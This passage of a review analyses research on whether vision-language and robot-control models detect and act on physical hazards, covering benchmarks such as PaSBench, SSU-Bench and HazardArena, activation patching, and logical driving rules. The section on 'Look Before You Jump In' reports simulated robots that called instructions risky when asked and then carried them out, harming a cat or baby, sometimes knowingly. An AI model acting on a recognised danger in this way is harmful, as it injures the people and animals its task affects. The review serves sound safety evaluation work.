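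The researchers also trained several models on a separate set of about 65,000 questions. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's open-ended score by 10.4 points (from 61.1 to 71.5) when GPT-4o graded the answers, but by only 2.4 points (from 70.9 to 73.3) when people graded them. GPT-4o had helped write the training annotations, so the model may partly have learned to answer in a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Yu and colleagues treat the gain measured by human raters as the conservative estimate. The training and test sets may also overlap, because both list 307 panoramas, although the researchers describe the panoramas as reserved for evaluation.

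TSHA has no score for people answering the same questions, but *Cross-Cultural Safety Judgments in Child Environments* (Anemeta and Rzepka, 2025) compared models with people. Forty-eight volunteers looked at 16 photographs of homes and school activity rooms in Japan and Poland, where adults had set out hazards such as scissors and electric cables. The volunteers named up to three dangers in each photograph, rated them from 1 to 5 and wrote what they would do about them. Five models did the same task: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. People and models answered in English, French, Polish or Japanese.

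People and models agreed on obvious dangers. In one photograph, all five models and the Polish speakers named the scissors. The people rated them 4.5 on average, and the models' ratings ranged from 4.0 to 5.0. The paper reports a similarity of 0.997 for this item, but that mostly means both groups used the Polish word for scissors. However, people sometimes named the clutter as a whole, while the models listed individual objects, such as a pillow and a toy pushchair.

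Anemeta and Rzepka conclude that people strongly prefer direct action, such as taking the dangerous object away, and that models use it too little. But their figures show a clear difference in only one language.

| Language | Number of people | "Remove object", people (%) | "Remove object", models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16 | 53.6 | 56.1 |
| French | 10 | 54.9 | 54.0 |
| Polish | 9 | 64.4 | 55.0 |
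| Japanese | 13 | 46.1 | 45.8 |

There were only nine Polish speakers, so that gap could easily reflect the habits of two or three people. In Japanese, though, the models recommended warning or supervising the child more often than people did (17.6% of suggestions against 8.3%). Advice to supervise the child is weak, because parents would want such a system mainly for when they are not watching.

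### Raising the danger unasked

*Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PaSBench, a test in which the user asks no question. Of its 416 scenarios, 128 consist of one to four pictures, and 288 are written logs of where a person is, what is around them and what they are doing. Every scenario stops before the accident. In typical cases, someone gathers wild mushrooms to eat or goes out and leaves a space heater on.

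The models did get some help from a system prompt that told them to act as a reminder assistant. It directed them to look for danger without identifying the danger. A model given another task, such as describing a room or planning how to clean it, would have less prompting to mention the heater.

Yuan and colleagues tested 36 models, running each one 16 times on every scenario it could process. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer identified and explained the right risk, and a manual check of 2,048 judgements found 94.5% correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the pictures, with an average accuracy of 71%, and scored 64% on the logs. Smaller models did much worse, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring 23% on the pictures and GPT-4.1-nano scoring 20% on the logs.

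The abstract also reports that top models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro "miss 45-55% risks in repeated trials". This is easy to misread. A risk counts as missed here if the model failed to catch it in even one of the 16 runs. On the pictures, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 55% of the risks every time. To reach an average of 71%, it must have caught the other 45% of risks in about 36% of runs:

(71 − 55) / 45 ≈ 0.36

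If the model had an independent 71% chance of catching the risk in each run of every scenario, it would have caught only about 0.4% of the risks all 16 times (0.71¹⁶). Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain scenarios. The model would protect a user well against some dangers and poorly against others, and the user would not know which.

Yuan and colleagues attribute these failures to unstable reasoning rather than missing knowledge. They first turned the safety facts behind the picture scenarios into statements and asked models whether each was true. Every model they tested this way scored above 80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87%. They then gave two models the relevant safety rule for scenarios each had failed and asked whether anything in the scene broke it. On the logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the problem in 74% of its earlier failures and GPT-4.1-nano in 68%. GPT-4.1-nano also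 caught 87.5% of the picture risks at least once in 32 runs, compared with about 30% in a single run.

These results make it unlikely that the models lack the facts, but they are weaker evidence about reasoning. All the statements in the knowledge test were true, which favours a model that tends to agree, although it also had to give a correct explanation. The second test gave the model the rule to check. Someone who overlooks a heater may notice it after reading "never leave a space heater on when you go out", so success on this test does not show whether the original problem was attention, memory or reasoning. In the repeated runs, a model that names a different plausible danger each time will eventually name the right one, and because every scenario contains a risk, its wrong guesses are not penalised.

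The researchers describe the problem in two ways. In one part of the paper, they write that the bottleneck might be recalling the right safety knowledge, since the reasoning model o1 did notably worse than several models without special reasoning training. In another, they call the problem "unstable proactive reasoning". Both may describe the same failure, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but does not apply it unless the prompt points to it.

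This suggests having a model propose possible dangers several times and then check each one. PaSBench can't show how well this would work because each extra attempt could raise a false alarm, and it has no safe scenarios in which to measure them.

### Warning in time

HomeSafe-Bench consists of 438 videos in which a household robot does something dangerous. Some come from a simulator and others from Veo 3.1, Google's video generator. A model receives two seconds of video at a time, with the time printed on each frame, and must output either "Safe" or the time the danger begins.

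| Model | Any warning (%) | Too early (%) | Between onset and deadline (%) | No warning, or after impact (%) | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0 | 53.9 | 22.2 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.0 | 47.0 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 24.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1 | 37.9 | 13.9 | 29.2 | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6 | 66.9 | 14.8 | 9.6 | 18.4 |

InternVL3.5-8B had the best timing score of all the systems tested, ahead of HD-Guard, the researchers' own two-speed detector, which scored 24.9. It gave a warning in 97% of the videos, but the warning fell between the onset and the deadline in only 22% of them. More than half of its warnings came before the robot had started doing anything dangerous. This would not have been visible from detection rates alone, particularly because every video becomes unsafe at some point.

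Some of these early warnings may have been reasonable. The researchers prompted the models to focus on the very beginning of the risky behaviour, which encourages early alarms. People also disagreed about when it began. Two annotators marking the intent onset in the same video differed by 1.09 seconds on average, and their agreement was only 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers labelled 238 videos again to settle disagreements, but a warning half a second "too early" is still weak evidence of an error.

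The timing scores overstate how early the models could warn someone, because they depend on the time a model names, not on when its answer arrives. A model can see the rest of the two-second window before naming a moment within it, and then it needs time to compute. In a separate measurement, Qwen3-Omni, another VLM, took 6.25 seconds on average. With that delay, a warning in the kitchen scene that correctly named 5.0 seconds would reach the parent at about 11 seconds, after the water had landed.

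Pu and colleagues grade severity separately on four levels. Injury levels range from harm that needs no medical care to life-threatening harm. Property damage levels depend on the cost of repair, from under 100 yuan to over 10,000. Models, especially smaller ones, tended to overrate severity, though some mid-sized models underrated it. Severity doesn't affect the timing score, so a late warning about a spilled drink loses as many points as a late warning about a fatal fall.

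The models also failed in different ways depending on the severity of the hazard. With minor hazards, they often overlooked the object that mattered. The omission rate was 48.0% for GPT-5.1 and 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B, which the researchers attribute to small, inconspicuous visual signs. Life-threatening hazards were easier to see, but the models more often failed to work out what would happen next, with a rate of 17.2% for one Qwen3 model. In one video, a robot puts a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 identified both objects and commented on how gently the robot placed the container, but it did not infer that a sealed container can burst when heated, and it judged the action safe.

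Part of this pattern may come from the way the researchers defined the errors. They counted overlooked objects only for hazards that are visually obvious or depend on a physical property such as heat or weight, and reasoning failures only for hidden or delayed hazards. If a model detects an obvious hazard but fails to reason correctly about it, the error therefore fits neither category. If the life-threatening videos contain more hidden hazards, they will produce more reasoning failures even if severity itself has no effect.

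### From one dashcam picture to a likely accident

Drivers often have to predict a hazard from someone else's intentions. Charoenpitaks, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-Modal AI for Driving Hazard Prediction*, give the example of a pedestrian with a raised hand and a taxi driving just ahead of the camera car. A driver can reason as follows:

1. The pedestrian has raised a hand.
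2. The most likely cause is that the pedestrian wants the taxi.
3. The taxi may therefore stop suddenly.
4. The camera car may then hit it from behind.

The second step is abductive reasoning, or inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. Recognizing the danger from the ball in the road also requires this step. Extending the path of each moving object would not reveal the danger from the taxi, because the taxi is still driving normally.

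To test this kind of reasoning, Charoenpitaks and colleagues built DHPR, a set of 14,975 dashcam pictures, none of which was followed by an accident. Annotators imagined the car was going 1.5 times as fast as it seemed, decided whether an accident could happen within a few seconds, and described it. They also drew boxes around up to three things involved, such as a pedestrian and a taxi.

The models received these boxes along with the picture. This sensibly narrowed down the possible answers, but it meant that somebody had already noticed the hazard for them. GPT-4 scored the models' explanations by comparing them with the annotators'. The researchers' own model, trained on the task, scored 58.5 out of 100, and GPT-4V scored 50.0 without any such training. Both models are now outdated, but such answers are still difficult to mark because a model may lose points for predicting a different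 but equally plausible accident.

### Predicting from video whether an accident will follow

In *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, January 2026), a model has to predict whether something dangerous is about to happen in a video. The 986 clips come from driving and protest videos, and the accidents are real. Each dangerous clip shows the first signs of trouble, such as a car entering a junction against the traffic, and stops before the accident or violence.

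The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. They come from the paper's main results table, because its text gives different scores for some models. The last row is instead calculated from the number of clips in each class.

| | Car crashes (F1) | Protests (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.48 |
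| Calling every clip dangerous | 0.67 | 0.62 |

People did far better than every model. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to score higher than a rule that calls every clip dangerous, and on car crashes it did so by just 0.02. Part of the gap on the protest videos exists because the researchers looked for videos on which five other models disagreed.

The human lead is also difficult to interpret because the dangerous driving clips are much shorter than the safe ones, averaging 1.4 seconds against 3.5. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, labelling every clip under 2.4 seconds dangerous would be correct more than nine times in ten, without any visual information. People may have used this clue, though the models evidently did not.

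Luo and colleagues conclude that models lack genuine reasoning about time, because shuffling or reversing the frames barely changed the scores. This is weak evidence for car crashes, because the models received one frame per second and a typical dangerous clip gave them only one or two frames to shuffle. The result is more informative for the protest clips, which are longer. Accuracy on the protests also fell when the first sign came earlier, which is when a warning would give people more time to act. It was typically 45–50% when the sign came one second before the incident and 36–44% when it came 20 seconds before.

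The researchers also examined 120 of Gemini's wrong answers on the driving videos. They found perception errors in 38% and reasoning errors in 92.5%, and many answers had both. Models that wrote out their reasoning were 15 to 26 percentage points less accurate when they corrected themselves along the way. Luo and colleagues attribute this to overthinking, but models may also correct themselves more often on difficult clips, many of which they would have got wrong anyway.

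### Roads in Bangladesh

Much of the best-known driving data comes from places with lane markings, signals and pavements. *BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 500 pictures of roads in Bangladesh, where rickshaws, buses, motorcycles and pedestrians often share the same space. The models had to decide whether a picture contained a major hazard, choose its main category, judge whether the risk was immediate or latent (likely to emerge later), and rate its severity.

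| | Hazard present (%) | Category (%) | Timing (%) | Severity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.0–89.2 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 58.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 88.0–89.2 | 35.0 | 12.4 | 61.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 88.0–89.2 | 27.6 | 1.6 | 49.8 |
| Always the same answer | 89.0 | 41.0 | 80.8 | – |

The first column gives the range for the three models together. The last row shows what a program would score by always answering "hazard", "rickshaw" and "latent". No model clearly beat that program on any of the three judgements. Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly did the same for categories, choosing the one for rickshaws and similar three-wheelers in 426 of the 500 pictures, though it was correct for only 205. InternVL3-8B had the best severity score but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases.

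The timing scores are so low mainly because the models treated latent risks as immediate. MiniCPM-V-4.6 never answered "latent". This error could make a car brake for a pedestrian partly hidden behind a bus when slowing down would be enough. However, latent and immediate risks are hard to tell apart in a single picture that shows neither speed nor direction. One student labelled each picture and two of the four annotators reviewed them all, so there is no independent measure of how much people agree on the labels.

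Al Maruf and colleagues also examined whether models infer Western road features that are not there. They marked 57% of the pictures as likely to cause such mistakes, and the models flagged fewer than 4%. The flags measure whether a model identifies a picture as potentially misleading, not whether it makes the mistake, so a model could leave a picture unflagged and still describe the road correctly.

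The study has no comparison pictures from outside Bangladesh, so it does not establish that the models' knowledge of hazards transfers poorly to that country. The same three models might do just as badly on pictures from Berlin or Boston. To measure a loss in transfer, researchers would have to ask the models the same questions about roads in Bangladesh and elsewhere, with a similar mix of hazards and labels that several people had agreed on.

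## From seeing a hazard to judging and acting on it

Suppose someone tells a household assistant to let a preschooler have the "sweet" on a saucer, but the "sweet" is a laundry detergent pod. If the assistant agrees, it may have failed to recognise the pod, or it may have recognised it and still judged the request safe. If the assistant controls a robot, it may even hand over the pod despite being able to say that the request is dangerous. Zhou drew a similar distinction for false alarms about excavators.

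Some failures are clearly perceptual, as when models overlooked inconspicuous objects in Pu and colleagues' household videos. To tell whether other failures come from recognition or judgement, researchers have to test both on the same picture.

### Pairs that differ in one detail

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, introduced a test of this kind in October 2026. They called it SSU-Bench, for "Safe + Safe → Unsafe", because every image and every request in it is harmless alone and only the combination can be unsafe. It consists of minimal pairs:

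- **57 text pairs** share an image and differ in one word of the request. With a picture of a railing at a cliff edge, it is safe to stand "behind" the railing and unsafe to stand "beyond" it.
- **60 image pairs** share a request and differ in one small region of the image. In the saucer pair, only the item on the saucer changes.

The changed region typically covers less than 3% of the image, and the rest is identical pixel for pixel. An earlier test, *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024), also paired the same request with safe and unsafe scenes, but its scenes are separate pictures that can differ in many ways.

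Each image pair also comes with a perception question about the changed detail, such as whether the item on the saucer is a laundry detergent pod. If a model answers this correctly but judges the request safe, the error is unlikely to come from failing to recognize the detail.

"Unsafe" has a broad meaning in SSU-Bench. In one pair, changing a traveller's beanie to a turban makes the request to send him to extra security screening discriminatory. Such pairs have little to do with physical hazards, although most of the others involve them.

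### Recognised but judged safe

The three main models date from 2025. The table shows their results on the 60 image pairs.

| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception question right for both images | 51 | 48 | 48 |
| Safety verdict right for both images | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Unsafe images judged safe (misses) | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Misses in which the model recognised the detail | 19 | 30 | 12 |
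| Safe images judged unsafe (false alarms) | 8 | 8 | 22 |

In 61 of the 78 misses, the model had recognised the detail. The models almost never reached a correct verdict without recognising the details, but recognising them was often not enough. Across the three models, the verdicts were right in 65 of the 147 pairs where the model answered both perception questions correctly, and in only 1 of the other 33.

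Random guessing would also get about 15 of 60 pairs right, the same as InternVL3. But the models were not guessing, since they gave the safe image a higher probability of "safe" than the unsafe image in 77% to 83% of comparisons. InternVL3 leaned so far towards "safe" that it still gave many unsafe images a probability above 50%.

The perception question also helps the model by naming the pod and its location, so a model could answer correctly without having noticed the pod when it judged the request. A habit of answering "yes" explains little, though, because in 54 of the 61 cases the model also correctly answered "no" for the safe image.

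Two other tests found a similar gap. In *SafeGesture* (2026), GPT-4o recognised hand gestures 98.4% of the time but was right about their safety meaning only 53.3% of the time, which is worse than a rule that ignores the picture. In *EgoSafe* (2026), which uses first-person scenes, GPT-5 scored 85 for its descriptions and 75 for its reasoning, and InternVL 3.5 scored 81 and 53. Descriptions and reasoning were scored on different scales, but people scored about 89 on one and 90 on the other, so the models' lower reasoning scores are probably not just because that part was harder.

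The direction of the errors is less consistent. Qwen2.5-VL mostly missed dangers in SSU-Bench, but in *SafeGesture* it overstated the danger in 33.1% of cases and understated it in 1.9%. A model that tends towards misses or false alarms on one test may therefore not do so on another.

### How activation patching works

To find out where the verdict goes wrong, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues looked inside the models. The language model in a VLM passes image tokens, which represent parts of the picture, and text tokens through a series of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B). After each layer, every token has a state, which is a long list of numbers. A mechanism called attention lets a token's state take in information from other tokens, mostly earlier ones.

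Activation patching copies internal states from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give an example in which the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" in the first run and "The Colosseum is in" in the second. If copying one component's state from the first run into the second makes the model answer "Paris", that component is probably important for the answer.

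For a pair of images, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the safe image and store its states.
2. Run it on the unsafe image and record the probability of the verdict "safe".
3. Run it on the unsafe image again, but at one layer replace the states of certain tokens with the stored ones. Let the later layers continue as usual, and record the new probability.

The effect is the normalised recovery:

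recovery = (P_patched − P_unsafe) / (P_safe − P_unsafe)

P_safe, P_unsafe and P_patched are the probabilities of the verdict "safe" for the safe image, the unsafe image and the third step. With invented values of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.68, recovery is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70, so copying the states restored 70% of the difference in probability between the two images. A recovery of 0 means that copying had no effect, and 1 means that it raised the probability to its value for the safe image.

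Minimal pairs suit this method because the tokens of the two inputs line up one by one. The usual alternative is to disrupt the input with random noise. Zhang and Nanda found that the two approaches can identify different components. They recommend matched inputs because noise may put a model into states that never occur in normal use. In SSU-Bench, adding noise to the unsafe image changed the verdict to "safe" for only 28 of the 66 image pairs that the models had judged correctly.

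### Three stages of a verdict

The researchers repeated the patching at every layer, using pairs that the models had judged correctly. In the early layers, the information that determines the verdict is in the image tokens for the changed region. Copying those tokens gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, depending on the model, while copying the same number of random image tokens gave at most 0.02.

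In the middle layers, the effect shifts to the text after the image, where recovery peaks at 0.59 to 0.94. This text is the same for both images, so its states can differ only through information from the image.

In the later layers, the verdict is in the final token, the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer. Copying this token's state had almost no effect before a certain layer, which the researchers call the handoff layer, and restored the verdict almost fully from that layer on (0.91 to 0.96). For image pairs, the handoff layer was layer 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL, 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and 26 of 48 in Gemma-3. For text pairs, it was the same layer or one layer later.

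This route was tested by blocking attention between groups of tokens. When the final token could not attend to the image at all, at least 92% of the difference between the two verdicts remained. When the text after the image could not attend to the image in the most important layers, only 24% to 56% remained. Information from the image therefore reaches the answer mainly through the text that follows it.

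This route is not specific to safety. It also appears for the perception questions in SSU-Bench. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found a similar route for ordinary questions, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues then looked at 59 hazards that the models had recognised but failed to judge unsafe, leaving out two cases in which the model had also misjudged the safe image. For each stage, they used the correctly judged pairs to calculate the average difference between the states for unsafe and safe images, then measured how far these hazards moved the states in that direction. In the changed region, the states moved as far as in the correctly judged pairs. In the text after the image, they moved only 9% to 20% of that distance, but 75% to 85% when the model answered the perception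 question about the same images.

The image tokens therefore represent the pod normally, but little of that information reaches the text tokens when the model is judging safety. In these cases, the text tokens also attend less to the changed region. Two of the models showed this lower attention even for the safe image, so the scene and the request seem to determine where the text tokens attend, whether or not a hazard is there.

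### Strengthening attention to the image

If the information gets lost between the image and the text, strengthening that connection should help. For each image token, the researchers calculated how far it would push the text towards "unsafe" if the text attended to nothing else. They multiplied the text's attention weights for the top 10% of image tokens by 32, before the model rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. This repair needs no further training or changes to the prompt. They chose its settings on half of the image pairs and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

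| Method | Missed hazards recovered (of 59) | Pairs judged correctly (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 66 |
| Strengthening the selected image tokens | 32 | 93 |
| Shifting the threshold for "unsafe" | 18 | 78 |
| Pushing the final token's state towards "unsafe" | 14 | 66 |
| Strengthening random image tokens (average) | 14 | 74 |
| Strengthening all image tokens | 12 | 77 |

The repair teaches the model no facts about detergent pods, so the model probably already had the knowledge it needed for many of the recovered hazards. This counts against the idea that it lacked common sense. However, the results with random tokens show that some hazards are recovered by almost any disturbance. The repair also adds some information, because it uses labelled pairs to find the "unsafe" direction.

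The same boost in later layers, after information from the image has reached the text, recovered only one hazard, which supports the diagnosis. Without any retuning, the repair also increased the number of correct pairs on the 2024 test, from 107 to 137 of 600 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3. All three models still misjudged more than half of the pairs.

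The repair also caused 15 new false alarms among the 142 safe images that the models had judged safe. If one scene in 1,000 were hazardous and this rate held, the repair would add more than 80 false alarms for every hazardous scene. It would not correct the false alarms that Zhou studied, because it moves verdicts only towards "unsafe".

The samples are small. The 59 missed hazards come from three models tested on the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent. InternVL3 accounts for 18 of the 32 recoveries, and Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 for seven each. The evidence for the three stages is stronger, because they reappeared on 46 new text pairs, which the researchers wrote after settling their methods, and in two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. These two models had recognised the detail in 47 of their 56 misses. The researchers report the repair only for the three older models.

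It is also unclear how far the results apply beyond yes/no verdicts. The researchers compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word, so the model could not reason before answering. A model that first described the saucer in writing might mention the pod on its own. In a separate experiment with free-form answers, pushing the models' internal states towards "unsafe" raised the share of answers with a warning from 42–53% to 60–82%, so the internal verdict seems to influence longer answers. But the attention repair was tested only on yes/no verdicts, and it requires access to a model's weights, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

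### Judging correctly and acting anyway

*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compares how models describe a danger with how they act, using 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra described this as risky when asked. When it controlled the robot, it planned to keep clear of the cat but still hit it with the door.

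Twelve VLMs received the same instructions as a yes/no question about risk and as a task for the robot. The table shows six of the VLMs.

| | Called risky when asked (%) | Refused as unsafe when acting (%) | Caused harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 |
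| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |

Qwen3-VL-235B did little harm because it failed at 94% of the tasks. The other models were much better at answering questions about risk than at acting safely, but the first column probably overstates how well they judge danger. The risk questions covered only hazardous instructions, so a model that calls everything risky would score 100%.

Chang and colleagues also sorted the 1,224 harmful episodes by the short comments that the models wrote after choosing their actions. In 49%, the comments never mentioned the victim or treated the source of danger as a hazard. In 26%, they mentioned the victim or the source correctly but gave no sign that the model had recognised a danger, and in 9% they got the facts wrong, for example by describing a lit stove as off. In only 16%, the comments showed that the model had recognised a danger and went ahead anyway. In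 most of these failures, therefore, the model apparently didn't recognise the danger while it was acting, although it could do so when asked. The comments are short, however, and may leave out dangers that the model had recognised.

Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, identified a danger in 68% of its harmful episodes, but sometimes the wrong one. In one case, it avoided touching a baby but placed medicine next to the baby.

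Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the share of episodes with harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the models write brief reasoning before acting made almost no difference, which is some evidence that describing a hazard in writing does not make them take it into account when deciding what to do.

### Robot-control models

Vision-language-action models output movements rather than text, so researchers cannot ask them whether a task is dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests them on pairs of tasks that need the same movements, where only one task is dangerous. For example, a robot might hand a baby a toy in one task and a knife in the other. If a robot completes the safe task but not the dangerous one, lack of skill is a less likely explanation for the failure.

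A model called π0, fine-tuned only on safe tasks, completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones on a real robot arm, with a mannequin standing in for the baby. In simulation, four models improved at the dangerous tasks as they improved at the safe ones. Even failing a dangerous task is weak evidence of caution. When the task was to insert an object into a power outlet, one model succeeded 34% of the time but reached the point just before completion 62% of the time, so it often failed only at the last step.

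These results do not show whether anything inside the models responds to danger. Vo and Phung looked for such a response in *Beyond Behaviour* (October 2026). They showed three models (VLA-JEPA, GR00T N1.7 and X-VLA) frames from 1,506 generated videos. In each video, a robot causes harm, for example by dropping a mug or starting a fire. The instruction was always "complete the household task".

For each frame, they calculated how fast the model's internal state had changed since the previous sampled frame, about a tenth of a second earlier. They then compared this with the changes in calm frames, before any harm was visible:

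score = √ Σ [(change − average calm change)² / variance of calm changes]

The sum runs over all the numbers in the state. A high score means the state changed in an unusual way. Unlike the surprise scores of video prediction models, this score involves no prediction.

The scores rose as the harm approached and peaked when it became visible. The effect was clear in the vision and language parts of the models and weaker in the part that generates actions. But hazards also change the picture, as when a mug falls or fire alters the colours. When Vo and Phung compared only frames with similar amounts of motion and visual change, the difference in the vision and language parts shrank to about a third of its original size. Much of the apparent response to danger was therefore a response to these changes. The remaining third could reflect the harm or a visual difference that the controls did not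 capture.

To study the models' actions, the researchers rebuilt the positions of the robot's gripper and the danger in a simulator and measured the first movement:

R = (distance to danger before − distance after) / distance moved

If the gripper moves 4 cm and ends up 3 cm closer to the danger, R is 0.75. A movement straight towards the danger scores 1, and one straight away from it scores −1. In one set of videos, all three models usually moved towards the danger. In the other, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-JEPA did so again, while X-VLA moved towards it, away from it and sideways about equally often.

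This does not show that the models ignore danger. Harm in these videos tends to happen where the robot is working, so a model that just continued the task would also move towards it. Moving towards a dropped mug or a burning pan may even be the right response. The researchers did not measure first movements in calm frames, so it is unknown whether seeing harm changed the movement. They also had to leave out more than half of the frames, mostly because the gripper was not visible or they could not reproduce its position accurately.

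## Adding common sense as logical rules

When a model has relevant knowledge but does not apply it, developers can write that knowledge down as logical rules. A separate program then checks the model's output against the rules and changes any output that conflicts with them. McCarthy's 1959 proposal also combined facts with logic, but people supplied the facts. In newer systems, a neural network extracts the facts from camera images, so its detection errors can lead to wrong conclusions.

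### Labels that cannot go together

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added rules to an existing collection of 22 driving videos from Oxford, each about eight minutes long. Every box in these videos has labels from a list of 41, made up of 10 agents (such as pedestrians, buses and traffic lights), 19 actions and 12 locations. A typical box might be labelled "pedestrian, waiting to cross, left pavement".

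The researchers wrote 243 constraints, or logical rules that a model's output must satisfy. Most of them (214) forbid a pair of labels, such as "red" and "green" for the same traffic light. Others limit an action to certain agents, so that only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross. The rules reduce the possible combinations of the 41 labels from 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, to 4,985,868.

Six video models of the time broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes labelled a light both red and green, but many of the violations probably came from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. Two of the rules require every box to have an agent and every agent other than a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules, and most predictions broke roughly two. The share of predictions with a violation also rose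 to 99% when the researchers set the threshold for accepting a label at 0.9, which leaves fewer labels.

### A penalty for breaking a rule

One way to use a constraint is to add a penalty to the loss during training. The rule about traffic lights can be written as "not red or not green". In ordinary logic this is either true or false, but training needs a quantity that changes gradually. Fuzzy logic provides one by allowing degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If a model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "green" 0.6 (invented figures), then "not red" is true to degree 0.2 and "not green" to degree 0.4. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three standard ways of combining such values:

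| Type of fuzzy logic | Truth of "not red or not green" | Penalty (1 − truth) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gödel | the larger of 0.2 and 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.60 (at most 1) | 0.40 |

The constrained loss adds up the penalties for all the rules:

loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ (1 − truth of rule)

The number α sets how much weight the rules get. The penalty does not depend on the light's actual colour. With the product version, it pushes "green" down slightly harder than "red" because "green" has the lower probability. Only the ordinary loss, which uses the annotators' labels, can teach the model which colour is right. Because the penalty applies only during training, the finished model can still break the rules.

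### Correcting the output

A constrained output guarantees that the final labels obey the rules. With a threshold of 0.5, the example model labels the light both red and green, so a program has to remove one of the labels. The simplest policy is to change as few labels as possible, but removing either label counts as one change, so the policy doesn't favour the more probable colour. This policy lowered the scores of all six models.

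A better policy gives each change a penalty equal to the model's average precision for that label multiplied by its confidence in its current answer. If the average precision is 0.5 for "red" and 0.4 for "green" (also invented), the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for removing "red" and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for removing "green", so the program removes "green". Finding the correction with the lowest penalty can be very slow in principle, but here it took milliseconds at most.

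The guarantee is only that the outputs are consistent, so they can still be wrong. If the light is red but the model is slightly more confident in "green", the program may replace contradictory outputs with a confident wrong answer. The contradiction might have been more useful to a car, as a sign that the detector was unreliable at that moment.

### Small gains in accuracy

The best model, RCGRU, improved from 30.78 to 31.81 in mean average precision with both a constrained loss and a constrained output. A predicted box counts as correct in this score if the area it shares with the annotated box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. The constrained loss alone brought the score to 31.78, so correcting the output added only 0.03. The best variants of the other five models gained between 0.2 and 1.4 points. These gains are slightly overstated because the researchers tried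 nine variants of each model, with several settings, and reported the best setting for each variant.

It is also unclear why the scores rose. Giunchiglia and colleagues report that the constrained loss never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule, so the penalty may have improved accuracy slightly in some other way, for example by discouraging overconfident labels.

Khan, Teeti and colleagues (2024), in *ROAD-Waymo*, repeated the experiment on a larger collection of 198,000 frames from American cities, with 251 rules adapted from the original ones. These are the test scores for a model called I3D:

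| | Agents | Actions | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 19.61 | 16.00 | 15.72 |
| Gödel penalty | 19.96 | 15.66 | 16.89 |
| Łukasiewicz penalty | 19.89 | 16.13 | 15.84 |

Only the Gödel penalty's effect on locations exceeded half a point, and the same penalty slightly lowered the score on actions. Training took about 2.75 times as long. A different detector, YOLOv8, scored 31.6 on agents without any rules, so changing the detector would have improved the labels far more than adding rules did.

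The rules were more useful for finding mistakes in the annotations. Khan and colleagues checked the human labels automatically, sent every violation back to the annotators and repeated this four times, which led to 6,276 corrections. Giunchiglia and colleagues had dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some of the Oxford annotations broke it. Khan and colleagues kept it and corrected the annotations instead.

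### Reading the road from other drivers

Each rule in both datasets concerns the labels of a single box. A human driver can also use one part of a scene to correct a mistake about another. If the light ahead looks green but a stream of cars is crossing from the side, the light is probably red.

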